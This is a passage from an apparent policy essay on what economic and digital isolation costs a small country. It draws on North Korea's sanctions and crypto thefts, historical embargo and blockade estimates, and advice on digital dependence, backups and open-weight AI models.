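North Korea's nuclear weapons probably reduce its exposure to invasion, but they also brought on sanctions. KEI (2022), a Washington institute that studies the Korean economy, estimates that sanctions cost the country $8.71 billion in exports and $3.94 billion in imports between 2017 and 2020. Human Rights Watch found no sign that these losses had changed the government's behavior, and the government carried out 69 missile tests in 2022. A government that can make its people bear the losses from being cut off may resist for a very long time.

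North Korea also found money elsewhere. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) reports that it has earned an estimated $22 billion from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine since 2022. Its hackers have also stolen $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) by TRM Labs, a company that traces such thefts. About half of that came from a 2026 attack on the exchange Binance, which lost $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes. That is about a fifth of North Korea's yearly output.

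*North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies and other bodies froze nearly $2.8 billion of the Binance money, leaving about $3.6 billion. That would cover North Korea's 2025 trade deficit of $2.19 billion with more than $1 billion left over. Such theft offers a way around a financial blockade, but North Korea had to select gifted students and train them for years. AI now helps its hackers find and attack their targets.

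Few countries could copy North Korea's thefts, even if they were willing to break the law. A state without nuclear weapons would risk severe retaliation, and a leading AI power might learn to block the thefts. North Korea is also a poor example of a country that lives without digital technology. Its people are mostly offline, but its government depends on expert hackers, foreign exchanges to steal from, and a neighbor that sells it oil.

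### What isolation costs

Economists have estimated the cost of lost trade from three cases in which trade stopped or started abruptly. In December 1807 President Thomas Jefferson's government banned American ships from foreign trade, hoping to make Britain and France respect American shipping. Douglas Irwin estimated in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005) that the embargo cost the United States about 5 percent of its national income. Some trade continued through smuggling, and American workshops began to make previously imported goods.

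Japan did the reverse, opening to trade in 1859 after more than two centuries of near isolation. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown compared Japanese prices before and after the opening, and concluded in 2005 that trade would have raised Japan's income by at most 8 or 9 percent in the years just before it opened. Their estimate counts only the gain from buying some goods more cheaply abroad and selling others at a better price. It leaves out what Japan later gained from foreign machines and ideas.

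The most recent case is Gaza, which Israel and Egypt blockaded after Hamas took control in 2007. In *When Trade Stops* (2015), Haggay Etkes and Assaf Zimring compared households there with similar ones in the West Bank. They estimated that the blockade reduced living standards by 14 to 27 percent between 2007 and 2010, and that workers became about a quarter less productive.

The first two estimates are probably too low for a poor country today. The United States in 1808 had plenty of food and needed no imported diesel, and Japan had spent generations adapting to isolation. A country that pumps its water with imported engines would find it harder to do without trade. Gaza is closer to a small modern importer, but in those years it also went through a war, which added to its losses, and received aid, which probably limited them.

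The loss formula gives a similar result. If the invented country lost all foreign goods, not just the coalition's, it would lose nearly 10 percent of its income. A coalition cut-off would cost it 4.0 percent. By isolating itself, the country would give up more than twice as much every year to avoid a cut-off that might never happen. The formula gives no usable figure for losing all foreign finance, because it assumes that producers need at least some.

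A government might still accept this loss if it expected the leading power to demand something it could never agree to, such as its own removal from office. That would explain North Korea's choice better than any calculation about national income. The people living under such a government would seldom share this reason for preferring isolation.

### Staying low-digital on purpose

A government could keep digital technology to a minimum while trading normally. This costs far less than isolation, and paper records still protect the country from cyberattacks and withdrawn software.

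Forgoing digital technology means forgoing income. Suppose the technology would add 0.3 percentage points a year to the invented country's growth, which is a modest assumption. After 15 years its income would be 4.6 percent higher than without the technology, a gain larger than what it would lose today if the coalition cut it off. Even if its added digital dependence meant losing 2 percent of income in a digital cut-off, the country would still be richer during the cut-off than if it had never adopted the technology.

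A government that rejects digital tools to avoid one kind of dependence may also become less able to reduce several others. With a customs database, officials can find out in a day how much insulin entered the country last month. Good identity records help local banks convince foreign ones that their customers are not on a sanctions list, which may keep a payment route open. More efficient tax collection could pay for a diesel stockpile.

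Delaying the purchase of AI is easier to defend than refusing it permanently. The price of running AI is falling so fast that a country may save a great deal by waiting two or three years to buy an expensive system. This argument does not apply to electricity, basic phone coverage or a trained workforce, which take years to build and will be useful with whatever AI comes next.

The World Bank warns against both depending heavily on one supplier and trying to build everything at home. A small country that tried to make its own chips and models would lose the savings that come with a large market, take money from clinics and schools, and probably still need foreign parts. The World Bank instead recommends that countries use several suppliers and open-weight models, set strong rules on data, and bargain jointly with similar countries.

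This advice is good for a country such as Kenya, but a very poor state would have trouble following all of it. The World Bank itself notes that systems from different countries may not work together and may be subject to conflicting legal rules. A ministry with one technician could end up with two systems that nobody can repair. Such a ministry would do better to pay for a second supplier only where a failure would stop payments, customs or phone calls, and to choose one outside the first supplier's coalition.

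Open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back. A small model can run on a good office computer and can translate documents or help a nurse look up a dose. Serving a whole population would require a data center or a foreign cloud company, and the chips would still come from a major power or its partners.

The finance table suggests that a backup that can do a tenth of the work may remove much of a supplier's power, if it is ready to use. For many government offices, the cheapest backup is the paper system they already have. A ministry that installs a computer system should therefore keep printing its most important records and have staff work from them for a few days each year.
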